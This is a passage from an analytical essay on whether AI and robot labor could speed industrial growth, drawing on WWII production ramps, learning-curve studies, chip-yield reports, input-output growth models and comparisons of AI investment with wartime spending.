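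The estimate of 1.6 could be too high, because procurement is partly physical work. If 4 of the 9 months are spent waiting for a supplier to build a large machine, faster paperwork can save only the other 5, and the speedup falls to about 1.3. The estimate could also be too low, because construction crews often wait for parts, drawings or decisions. The last row of the table assumes that 3 of the 15 months are waiting of this kind. The factories that stopped in 1942 for lack of valves lost time in the same way, and good scheduling would have saved some of it.

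AI could also shorten the physical work by changing the design, for instance to use parts that another factory has already assembled. But concrete still has to harden, and engineers have to run new equipment before they can find all its faults.

Abundant planning could speed up a ramp even if no single project finished sooner. Wartime agencies and Indian textile firms both had too few people who could manage expansion, which limited how much they could take on at once. With enough AI managers, a company could start fifty plants in the same month instead of five. Each would still take at least a year, but ten times as much capacity would then open, if the company could get enough machines, materials and construction workers for all fifty.

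## Could AI make new production lines learn faster?

Each of those fifty new plants would probably waste material, stop often and need far more labor per unit at first than a year later. By May 1944, American aircraft makers needed about a quarter as much labor per pound of aircraft as in January 1941. If AI could cut a new line's labor needs that much within weeks, the same workforce could produce much more and do so much earlier.

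### The learning curve

The learning curve is the regular fall in unit cost, or in labor time, with each doubling of cumulative output. The usual formula is

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

where N counts everything made so far and b measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of N multiplies cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls 20% per doubling, b is about 0.32. Engineers also call this Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936 and later ran American wartime aircraft production.

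Todd applies the 20% figure to humanoid robots. Ten doublings raise output about a thousandfold and multiply cost by 0.8^10, or 0.11, so the cost of a robot would fall from $100,000 to about $10,000. The result depends heavily on the rate, and Todd cites estimates from 5% to 40% per doubling in other industries. Ten doublings would cut cost by only 40% at the low end of that range, but about 165-fold at the high end.

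Forethought collected similar estimates, expressed as the number of doublings needed to halve cost. Halving cost took 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy, and only 0.2 in computer chips. If cost falls 20% with each doubling, it halves every 3.1 doublings, close to Forethought's figure of 3 for the whole economy. Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots, so any slope for them is an educated guess.

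### What makes cost fall?

The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. The classic example is the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Leonard Rapping concluded in 1965 that labor per ship fell because workers and organizations learned from experience. The economist Peter Thompson reexamined the case in 2001 with better data on the yards' equipment. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), he found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning, and that labor productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital. Thompson also found that some of the apparent gain came from building lower-quality ships.

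If yards became faster mainly by installing equipment, AI could not produce the same gain just by learning quickly. It would have to get cranes and other equipment installed sooner.

Studies of individual plants also disagree about whether experience is the right measure. At Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, productivity stopped rising when production slowed, which led the economist Kazuhiro Mishina to reject cumulative output as the cause of the gains. But the hours needed to build each of Ford's M-20 armored cars kept falling even though output peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring.

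Some of the improvement came from deliberate effort under pressure. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) uses records of wartime aircraft production to study what happened when the military suddenly wanted more of a particular type. Plants improved their methods, outsourced work and fought absenteeism, mainly when they were already close to full capacity. An AI manager could look for such improvements from the first day, even without such pressure. Outsourcing is a less impressive gain, though, because some of the work moves to a supplier.

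### Experience or progress that would have come anyway?

A product can appear to have a learning curve even if nobody learns anything by making it. Suppose outside research lowers its cost by 5% a year. The lower price raises sales by 5% a year, and other growth in demand adds 10%. Cumulative output then grows about 15% a year while cost falls 5%, which looks like a learning curve where cost falls roughly 20% each time cumulative output doubles. But making units faster would not lower the cost here.

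Lafond and colleagues used the war to separate the two effects. Battlefield needs drove demand much more than prices did, so cheaper weapons were not the main reason for higher output. Production also rose, leveled off and fell, while in most industries it grows steadily and experience is hard to tell apart from the passage of time. They fitted this formula:

cost at time t = constant × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

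Z is cumulative output, including estimated pre-war production where an estimate was possible. The term e^(−at) captures progress that happens regardless of how much a plant makes. Most of the analysis compared monthly changes in cost with monthly changes in experience. If cost kept falling when experience barely grew, the formula attributed the fall to outside progress.

The largest set of monthly records covers labor hours per unit in 152 series: 124 for aircraft, 23 for Ford products (mostly vehicles) and 5 for ships. The second dataset gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products. The third contains ten price indices for War Department contracts, and the main estimate uses seven of them. The table converts the estimates of b into the fall in cost per doubling.

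| Measure | Average fall a month | Fall per doubling, from experience alone | Share of the fall from outside progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. Ignoring outside progress makes learning from experience look stronger than it was, and one version of the labor-hours estimate that does so gives the familiar 20% drop per doubling. Labor hours fell much faster than total cost, perhaps because plants added machinery or because aircraft, which dominate the labor-hours records, improved unusually quickly.

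The contract-price result is the weakest. When Lafond and colleagues allowed the rate of progress unrelated to experience to differ between War Department branches, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was wide. In all three datasets, the measured effect of experience also includes the effects of any research or investment that grew along with a product's output. The study is good evidence that large orders can lower costs, but it cannot show how much workers or engineers learned from each unit.

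*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that wartime manufacturing productivity fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, despite steep learning curves. A rapid conversion to robots could likewise put many factories at the expensive start of their learning curves at the same time, which makes a shorter start-up period especially valuable.

### Workers, engineers and machines

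A new line can be slow because workers are still learning their jobs, engineers have not fixed the process, or equipment is not ready. AI would help more with some of these than others.

Workers can learn a new production process quickly. The economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson studied a car assembly plant that was starting one. According to Chicago Booth, average defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks, halving about every three and a half weeks, and fell by another 10% over the rest of the study. If AI coaching had eliminated those first eight weeks, the plant would have saved about two months.

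The second shift's workers started seven weeks after the first shift and trained by watching it for a week, yet they did not begin with a high defect rate. Most of what the first shift had learned must therefore have been built into the line's tools and procedures, or been easy to pass on. This is a reason to think AI could speed up learning on new lines, because software can copy a procedure to another plant immediately.

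AI seems likely to save the most time on the engineers' work. Cameras and sensors could trace a defect to the machine that caused it, and a simulation could test dozens of fixes before anyone stopped the line. AI could then send the successful fix to every plant using the same equipment. If ten identical plants had previously learned separately, sharing every lesson would give each one ten times as much experience. On a 20% curve, that would cut cost by about half.

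Manufacturers already share some lessons, so the actual gain would be smaller. Lafond and colleagues review strong evidence that memory-chip makers learned from one another, even across borders. In studies of wartime shipyards, the effect ranges from mild to important. Copying would also not help the first plant to make a product, because it would have no earlier plant to learn from.

Equipment is harder to speed up. Engineers have to install each machine and then qualify it, which means running it until they can show that it reliably makes good parts. If a machine has to run for 1,000 hours without a serious fault, the test takes six weeks, however fast the AI analyzes the results. Simulation might justify a shorter test, and AI could qualify many machines at the same time. But a faulty machine would still need new parts, and those might take weeks to arrive.

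### Would AI shift the curve or steepen it?

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that superintelligent AI would provide a one-time gain and leave the slope of the curve unchanged. Suppose AI learns ten times as much as people do from each unit. After N units, it knows as much as people would after 10N, so

cost = first-unit cost × (10N)^(−b) = 10^(−b) × first-unit cost × N^(−b)

With a 20% curve, 10^(−b) is 0.48, so AI roughly halves cost once. Each later doubling of cumulative output still cuts cost by 20%. Halving the labor per unit would let the same workforce make twice as many units, about the same gain as American fighter production made in eight months. That is far short of the fivefold speedup in *AI 2027*, and it would not by itself make output keep growing faster.

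The gain looks more impressive when measured in time. A tenfold increase in experience equals about 3.3 doublings, so a program whose output doubled every eight months would reach a given cost about 27 months sooner.

Not all of this gain would arrive immediately. If people made the first 1,000 units and AI then took over, the next 1,000 would count as 10,000, for a total of 11,000. Cost per unit would fall by 54% over that second 1,000, compared with 20% under human engineers. AI could get some of the gain sooner if it found lessons that people had missed in the old production records.

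The wartime estimates suggest a smaller gain than Davidson's argument gives on a 20% curve. With the slopes that Lafond and colleagues attribute to experience alone, learning ten times as much from each unit would cut labor hours by 39%, contract prices by 22% and unit costs by 12%. AI might also speed up progress that doesn't come from production experience, but that would depend on better research rather than faster learning on the line.

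Others expect AI to make the learning curve steeper. One critic asked Davidson to imagine ten-year-olds running a robot factory with their parents' money. It seems unlikely that they would match Tesla's costs just by making ten times as many attempts. The critic also pointed out that modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first try, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Understanding can replace a lot of trial and error, so a much better engineer might gain an advantage that keeps growing.

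Davidson replied that a permanently steeper slope has strange consequences. Suppose people follow a 20% curve and AI follows a 30% curve. After AI's cumulative output has doubled ten times, people would need to have made about 63 times as many units as AI to reach the same cost. After twenty doublings, they would need about 4,000 times as many. He saw no clear reason why the advantage should keep growing. He suggested that the children would get stuck and stop improving, rather than keep learning along a flatter curve.

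The critic answered that human engineers could get stuck too, which would make the ratio extreme. Davidson agreed that this was possible, and that AI might discover much better ways to organize research, perhaps learning 10,000 times as much per unit. He also accepted that such a gain could arrive gradually and look like a steeper slope. On a 20% curve, even a gain that large would cut cost only about 19-fold.

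The one-time gain is the more reasonable assumption for the early years of a ramp, because it requires only that AI gets more out of each trial. It may also matter more in those years. If AI immediately halved a production line's cost and the line then followed a 20% curve, a line that started at the old cost and followed a 30% curve would not catch up until cumulative output had grown about 37-fold. The slope therefore matters most for forecasts of billions of robots, where output could double many more times.

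### Evidence from modern production lines

Chip factories are a good place to look for faster learning because manufacturers track yield, the share of chips that work. Intel began volume production with its 18A process in the second half of 2025. Its yield had reached 70% by November 2026, Shilov reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026). The figure comes from Intel's chief executive, who did not specify whether it meant chips that passed basic tests, met their performance targets or could be sold, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认* (2026).

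The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *英特尔18A良率提升成本下降 获微软订单股价反弹* (2026) that Intel's 18A manufacturing cost had also fallen, to about 40% below its first-quarter level. On a 20% learning curve, a drop that large would require cumulative output to grow about fivefold, which is plausible for a process so early in production. Ordinary learning could therefore explain the whole improvement, whether or not AI helped.

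Yield also cannot exceed 100%. If 70% of chips already work, perfect yield would lower the cost of each working chip by only 30%. After that, even a superhuman engineer could cut costs only in other ways, such as using fewer steps or cheaper materials.

Intel's experience suggests that ambitious designs can slow learning. Its finance chief blamed part of the 18A delay on trying to advance too far in one step, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). Engineers then concentrated on stabilizing performance before improving yield month by month. The next process, 14A, is ahead of where 18A was at the same stage. Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* that, according to Intel, 14A's defects are falling at a pace it had not seen since its 22-nanometer process. These are Intel's own accounts, and they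 are better evidence that lessons carry over between generations than that AI shortened the ramp.

Rapidus, a Japanese startup new to the most advanced chips, has had more trouble. It has made working transistors for its 2-nanometer process but reportedly struggles to combine them into working memory cells, which could delay mass production planned for 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). Simulating one transistor might not reveal such a problem, because it may appear only when many parts have to work together.

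Equipment makers already sell AI tools for this kind of work. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* describes software that combines a simulated memory chip with machine learning to find recurring faults with fewer test wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. Needing fewer test wafers would be valuable because a wafer can take months to pass through a factory. But this is a vendor's claim about finding faults, and it doesn't show how much sooner a factory reached full production. To measure that, a manufacturer would have to compare how long similar lines take to get from the first wafer to a target yield with and without the software.

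Tesla's Model 3 shows that more automation does not always speed up a new line. The company planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 but did not reach that rate until the end of June 2018. In April 2018, Elon Musk admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake, and Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that did not work. Better AI might have found the problem in a simulation or made the robots flexible enough to work around it. But it could also have led Tesla to automate even more before anyone had run the process successfully.

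## What would robot labor change that no past ramp had?

Faster learning lets each worker build more, but the wartime ramps also needed millions of additional workers. Employers had to recruit them from the existing population because factories could not make workers. American aircraft makers expanded their workforce about 21-fold in under four years, but the national workforce could grow far less.

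Between 1940 and 1944, American unemployment almost disappeared, the share of the population in civilian jobs rose by about 22%, and the average factory week lengthened by 18%. Even if everyone's hours had risen as much as factory workers', hours worked per person would have risen by only 44% (1.22 × 1.18). Fighter production, which grew 2.8-fold a year during the war, rose by 44% in about four months.

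Robots would remove this limit if they could do the work and factories could make enough of them. Growth would then depend on how fast machines, buildings and power plants could produce more of themselves. Forethought and Binder have both estimated this speed directly, without using past ramps as precedents.

### How long does a factory take to pay for itself?

Forethought starts by dividing the $5.4 trillion of physical capital that American manufacturers used in 2022 by the $2.6 trillion of value they added that year. The result is 2.1 years, so if manufacturers made nothing but new factories and equipment, they could double their capital in about two years.

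This arithmetic omits compounding, even though the first new factories could start producing before the two years were up. Capital growing continuously at 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, would double in about 17 months, although replacing worn-out equipment would lengthen that.

Forethought shortens its estimate of the doubling time from two years to about one. Labor makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, so the ratio is too favorable, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than compensate. Most of the reduction comes from its further assumption that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. If AI managers achieved only the 17% gain that consultants achieved in Indian textile plants, the doubling time would fall from 2.1 years to 1.8.

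As a check, Forethought estimates how quickly a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average worker could do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, which is expensive to do very quickly. It then shortens the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

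Forethought rightly puts less weight on this method. The robot's earnings depend on today's wages, which reflect a scarcity of workers that the robots would end. Neither method fully accounts for the mines, power plants and other industries that supply manufacturers.

### Counting every industry's inputs

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes these suppliers by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminum smelting, for example, show how much electricity and ore it uses. Companion tables record each industry's buildings and machines and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 and, according to Binder, came within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy changed far less in those five years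 than it would in an industrial explosion.

An imaginary economy with only one industry shows how the calculation works. Suppose each $1 of annual output uses up 50 cents of inputs, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents' worth of buildings and machines. To grow at rate g, the industry has to add 0.75g of new capital for each dollar of output. If nobody consumes anything,

1 = 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.75g

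so g is 0.6 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.6 years, or 14 months. With about 400 industries, each number becomes a table:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Per dollar of output, A gives the inputs each industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace, and B the capital it needs. Only one value of g lets every industry produce a positive amount. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

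Binder applies this to American production methods from 2017, with robots and computers replacing every worker. The doubling times in the table, calculated from the growth rates in the series, lengthen as he adds more costs. "Round-the-clock" operation still allows time for maintenance and tool changes.

| Costs included | Doubling time, current operation | Doubling time, round-the-clock |
|---|---|---|
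| Free labor | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computing added | 15 months | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy added | 16 months | 12 months |
| Construction lags added | 18 months | 14 months |
| Consumption added | 36 months | 26 months |

The construction lags average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit materials gradually, so an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. In the last row, people consume part of the output and save the rest according to a standard economic rule. If every machine ran every hour of the week, the 14 months would fall to 9. Binder expects a robot economy to be between those two figures, before accounting for consumption.

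The cost of robots matters more than Binder's 2026 article suggests. He writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, however, making robot bodies and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time under round-the-clock operation from 11 months to 18, before accounting for construction lags. Growth would still be very fast, but the higher costs would slow it more than the lags would.

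### The first doubling is the slowest

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy is far from that mix. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output, but it would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals such as steel from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would be only 1.4%.

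Binder estimates the delay with a simple model of an automated sector that starts with no capital. It reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, grows at the von Neumann rate g. The existing economy has a constant output, Y, and invests a fraction f of it in the automated sector each year:

dK/dt = gK + fY

Starting from K = 0, the solution is

K(t) = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If producing a dollar of annual output takes k dollars of capital, the automated sector matches the old economy when K reaches kY. Total output has then doubled, after

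T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

years. American investment in structures, equipment and housing is about 13% of GDP. Suppose all of it goes to the automated sector, so f is 0.13, and that g is 0.5 and k is 3. Then T is 2 × ln(12.5), or about five years. The second doubling takes only about two more years, because the automated sector already produces half of all output when it begins.

The amount of outside investment has a limited effect on how long the first doubling takes. If the old economy invested 0.1% of its output, the first doubling would take about 15 years, three times as long as if it invested 13%. If it invested 40%, close to the share of the American labor force in defense work in 1944, the first doubling would still take about three years.

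This model assumes that all output can be used to build factories, although some output, such as haircuts, can't. It also assumes that the old economy keeps producing as much as before, even if nobody replaces its worn-out equipment.

A more detailed version divides the economy into 71 industries and finds the fastest path from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing mix, while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Each industry can produce only as much as its plants allow, and all compete for new machinery and construction. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, largely because it is small compared with what a fast-growing economy needs. Utilities, mainly electricity and gas, take longest because they are already large and need a lot of capital. The table gives the years until their output reaches two and four times today's level, with robot and computing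 costs included.

| Conditions | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| Current operation, no construction lag | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Round-the-clock, no construction lag | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Round-the-clock, half-year lag, 50% of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Round-the-clock, one-year lag, 30% of output reinvested | 6.7 years | over 10 years |

The third row is more realistic because the first two assume that consumption doesn't grow. In the third row, electricity takes a little over four years to double, and the next doubling takes about half as long.

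Converting existing buildings and equipment saves at most a few months in this model. Much of the capital that a fast-growing economy would not need is housing, shops and hospitals, which people are still using and which would make poor factories. Wartime aircraft makers could benefit from converted car plants because they needed only a small part of the economy's capital, but an economy doubling as a whole has no comparable reserve to convert.

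### How do these rates compare with the war?

The robot economy in these models would grow more slowly than the fastest wartime products, but much faster than wartime industry as a whole.

| What grows | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, wartime | 5 months |
| US tanks, wartime | 6 months |
| US fighters, wartime | 8 to 11 months |
| Fully automated economy, before consumption | 14 months |
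| Electricity in the transition, second doubling | 28 months |
| Electricity in the transition, first doubling | 52 months |
| US industrial output, 1939–1944 | 53 months |

The first doubling of electricity would therefore be about as fast as the growth of American industry during the war. Wartime growth relied on idle plants and people who could still be recruited, and it peaked in 1941, before the country ran out of either. But the robot economy would speed up after its first doubling, because each round of growth would add both machines and workers.

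Comparing either set of figures with the growth of a single product can mislead. Robot production could grow faster than total output, as fighter production did, by drawing on the rest of the economy. In the 71-industry model with round-the-clock operation and no construction lag, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years, while electricity output only quadruples. A forecast of robot output can therefore show much faster growth than a forecast of total industrial output without contradicting it.

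### Old methods might suit robots better

These growth rates assume that robots would run factories much like those of 2017, which companies designed to save expensive human labor. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, so saving labor would hardly matter. It repeats the growth calculation with American tables going back to 1947, and finds that the growth rate with free labor has more than halved since then, as companies came to use more capital per unit of output.

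Using older methods for some goods is one possible improvement. Another is to leave out what an automated factory would not need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs in vehicles. With these removed and construction lags cut as far as the series considers feasible, the doubling time would be about nine and a half months. Machines could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment, because the economy will be vastly larger for most of the machine's life.

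With several of these changes combined, the central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months before consumption. At that rate, the whole automated economy would grow about as fast as wartime fighter production did. But the estimate assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay and matches the fastest demonstrated construction times. Binder is most confident about the gain from removing offices and other facilities for people. The gain from cheaper machines is much less certain because it depends on how far engineers could simplify each type of equipment.

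Construction lags also take away more of the gain as growth speeds up. Suppose capital produces a times its own value in new capital each year, and new capital takes L years to come into use. The growth rate then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a half-year lag, doubling the productivity of capital, a, from 1 to 2 raises the growth rate, g, from 0.70 to 1.13 per year. The doubling time falls from 12 months to a little over 7, rather than to 6.

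### If people still have to do some of the work

All these models assume that robots able to do the work already exist. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder, and the person who shared it on the EA Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because an input-output table can show how much steel a robot factory needs but not whether the robot will be able to connect a cable in a crawl space.

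Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would not stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before running out of people. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

The reply depends on how much work is left for people. If people still had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, a little over two doublings. Workers would also have to move to the right places and learn the remaining jobs, which might be the most skilled ones. The wartime aircraft industry offers some reassurance, since it trained about two million new workers in four years. But growth would still be limited, as it was in past ramps, by the need to move a fixed number of people to where they were needed.

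### Chips hidden inside a larger industry

A model with 71 industries can miss a shortage of one product. It treats electronics as a single industry, so it does not distinguish new capital for a camera factory from new capital for a chip plant. The shortage of precision reducers that Denain and Rivière describe is also hidden, because the model counts reducers as part of the much larger machinery industry.

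A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

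A low cost share is weak evidence that an input won't be a bottleneck. Valves were a tiny part of the cost of a wartime ship, but a shortage of them could delay the ship. If leading chip plants can't double their output each year at any price, their small share of the economy's capital hardly matters.

The number of chips that robots would need is very uncertain. The series uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second. A server with eight current AI chips performs about 30 times as many, so it could run about 30 robots, and 100 million robots would need about 27 million chips. But Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude, and at ten times his central figure the same robots would need 270 million chips.

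Another commenter suggested that only the most advanced chips might be hard to make in larger numbers. These require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short wavelengths of light to print the finest patterns. Older types of chip would be much easier to scale up. If robots could run on those, the bottleneck would be less severe, though each robot would need more chips and more electricity.

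### A perfect planner and willing buyers

The growth path in the 71-industry model also assumes a planner who knows every industry's needs years in advance and never makes a mistake. In 1942, by contrast, American agencies ordered far more than industry could produce. Binder expects markets to coordinate much of this growth, with investors outbidding other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. But investors could repeat the wartime agencies' mistake by starting more factories than suppliers could equip.

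Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption would hardly matter, because nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a good point about when an industrial explosion might begin, but a three-year delay would matter for how fast output grows after that, because it would nearly double the time to the first doubling. However, companies may have automated much of industry before such AI arrives, which would make the transition shorter than the model suggests.

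Weak demand could also limit growth. One commenter on the series asked who would want a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Consumer demand could therefore support at least three doublings if people had the income to pay, and an arms race could support many more.

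### Oil runs short before metals

Depleting the best mineral deposits would slow growth only slightly, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Copper has the tightest supply of the common metals. In an economy five times today's size, mining a ton of copper would take about twice as much equipment as it does now, because the remaining ore would be poorer. But mining equipment is a small part of all capital, and aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses.

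Oil is a more serious problem. The series estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable, and that doubling the world's capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion. Expanding the stock to five times its current size would take more oil than remains recoverable. Natural gas would last longer, and coal much longer still, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

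The alternative is to replace fossil fuels entirely with electricity. At projected 2030 costs and with round-the-clock operation, this would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 17 with nuclear power, or to 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Neither figure includes construction lags. The solar figure is also too optimistic because four hours of storage can't supply power through the night, as Binder acknowledged when a commenter pointed this out.

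The 14-month estimate therefore fits an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel. Its allowance for costlier mining and energy adds only about one month, while full electrification would add at least six. The difference matters little for the first doubling, when fossil fuels would still be available, but it makes the estimate less reliable for later doublings.

Binder's main reply to all such limits is that technology would keep improving. Within a few doublings, AI systems would greatly outnumber human researchers and could develop better batteries or substitutes for scarce materials. That seems likely, but the main strength of his calculation is that it relies on methods factories have already used, and this reply relies on technology that has yet to be developed.

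### Could the growth rate itself keep rising?

Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become easier to make. Based on learning curves in other industries, it estimates that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before their cost halved and the growth rate doubled.

Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. If this continued, any number of doublings would fit within six years of the start. No physical system can keep doubling without limit in a fixed time, so something has to slow the acceleration.

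Forethought considers energy as a limit and estimates that the Earth could support about 100 trillion humanoids if they used 5% of incoming sunlight. That is a billion times as many as manufacturers had produced at the time. Extending the learning curves that far gives a doubling time of a few days in the most cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the most aggressive one. Forethought doesn't treat these as forecasts, and the last one shows how little such an extrapolation can establish.

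The wartime records suggest a much slower acceleration. Lafond and colleagues found that experience alone lowered the unit cost of military products by about 4% for each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, halving the cost takes about 17 doublings, well outside Forethought's range. They estimated a larger drop for labor hours, 14% per doubling, which would halve them after about 4.6 doublings, but labor would be cheap in a robot economy. Research could lower costs faster than experience does, especially with AI researchers, though nobody has measured how much faster.

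The other machines and buildings also have to become easier to make. Cheap robots would not help much if power plants cost as much as before, and Forethought acknowledges that one type of capital with a slow learning curve could hold back the rest.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth heading toward infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It emphasizes generation time, which is how long one pass around a feedback loop takes. The paper analyzes AI research, where a loop can be short, but the loop for factories includes construction. With a half-year lag, the earlier formula implies that making capital ten times as productive would raise the growth rate only 3.8-fold, from 0.70 to 2.65 a year. The doubling time would fall from a year to about three months, and shortening it to weeks would require much faster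 construction as well.

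## Could an AI race produce wartime levels of urgency and spending?

A robot economy could double every year or two only if its owners put most of its output into new machines and buildings. Countries have redirected output on that scale before, but mainly to fight wars. In 2026, the four American companies that spend the most on AI infrastructure were investing a little over 2% of US GDP, close to the share the country spent on its military in 1940.

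### What wartime urgency cost

Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, a lecture on economic mobilization, compares military spending as a percentage of national output:

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | no figure | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |

The Soviet figures use constant prices, which track the volume of goods. On that basis, the American peak was 45%.

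The military share rose by 31 percentage points in the United States, 38 in Britain and 44 in the Soviet Union during each country's two years of fastest increase.

Fear of war was enough to produce some of the urgency and spending of wartime. American military spending reached 11% of GDP in 1941, though the country didn't enter the war until that December, and Soviet spending was 17% of GDP the year before Germany invaded. These figures are probably a better guide to an AI race than peak wartime spending, unless the race turns into a war.

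People often use the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon program as models of national urgency, but both were far smaller than a full wartime mobilization. Each cost 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five years and Apollo cost $98 billion over fourteen. The same peak share of today's GDP would give an AI program about $130 billion a year, less than the $220 billion Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026.

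### AI spending in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table converts these figures into annual rates and shares of US GDP, assuming GDP of $29 trillion in 2024, $31 trillion in late 2025 and $32 trillion in 2026.

| Period | Capital spending of the four companies | Share of US GDP |
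|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | 0.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025, annual rate | $457 billion | 1.5% |
| 2026, companies' own forecasts | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | $840 billion | 2.6% |

These totals are only a rough measure of AI spending. They include Amazon's warehouses and data centers outside the United States, but leave out every other company. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate by the data firm FactSet that put 2026 spending by large cloud companies near $800 billion, including some leases and customer prepayments. As a share of GDP, either total is more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak.

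Matching the American effort in World War II as a share of GDP would take about $13 trillion a year, 18 times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Their spending as a share of GDP has risen by 1.4 percentage points in two years. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 42% in about six years, whereas American military spending rose from 2% to 42% of GDP in three years.

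Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would be about 3% of GDP. That would be an extraordinary sum for private companies, but still far below American military spending in 1941. (These are amounts of money, and how many data centers and power plants they have bought is a separate question.)

### Anthropic's $895 billion

The AI company Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments in a November 2026 filing. That is more than the four larger companies will invest this year, but the payments run through 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045*, 2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic is due to pay $70.7 billion of that in the twelve months after September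 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

That works out to about $106 billion a year until 2030 and $30 billion a year afterward. At the higher rate, this single company's promised spending is a third of a percent of today's GDP, nearly the share the country spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Most of the money is for computing, much of it in data centers that other companies will build, so adding it to the cloud companies' investment would count some buildings twice.

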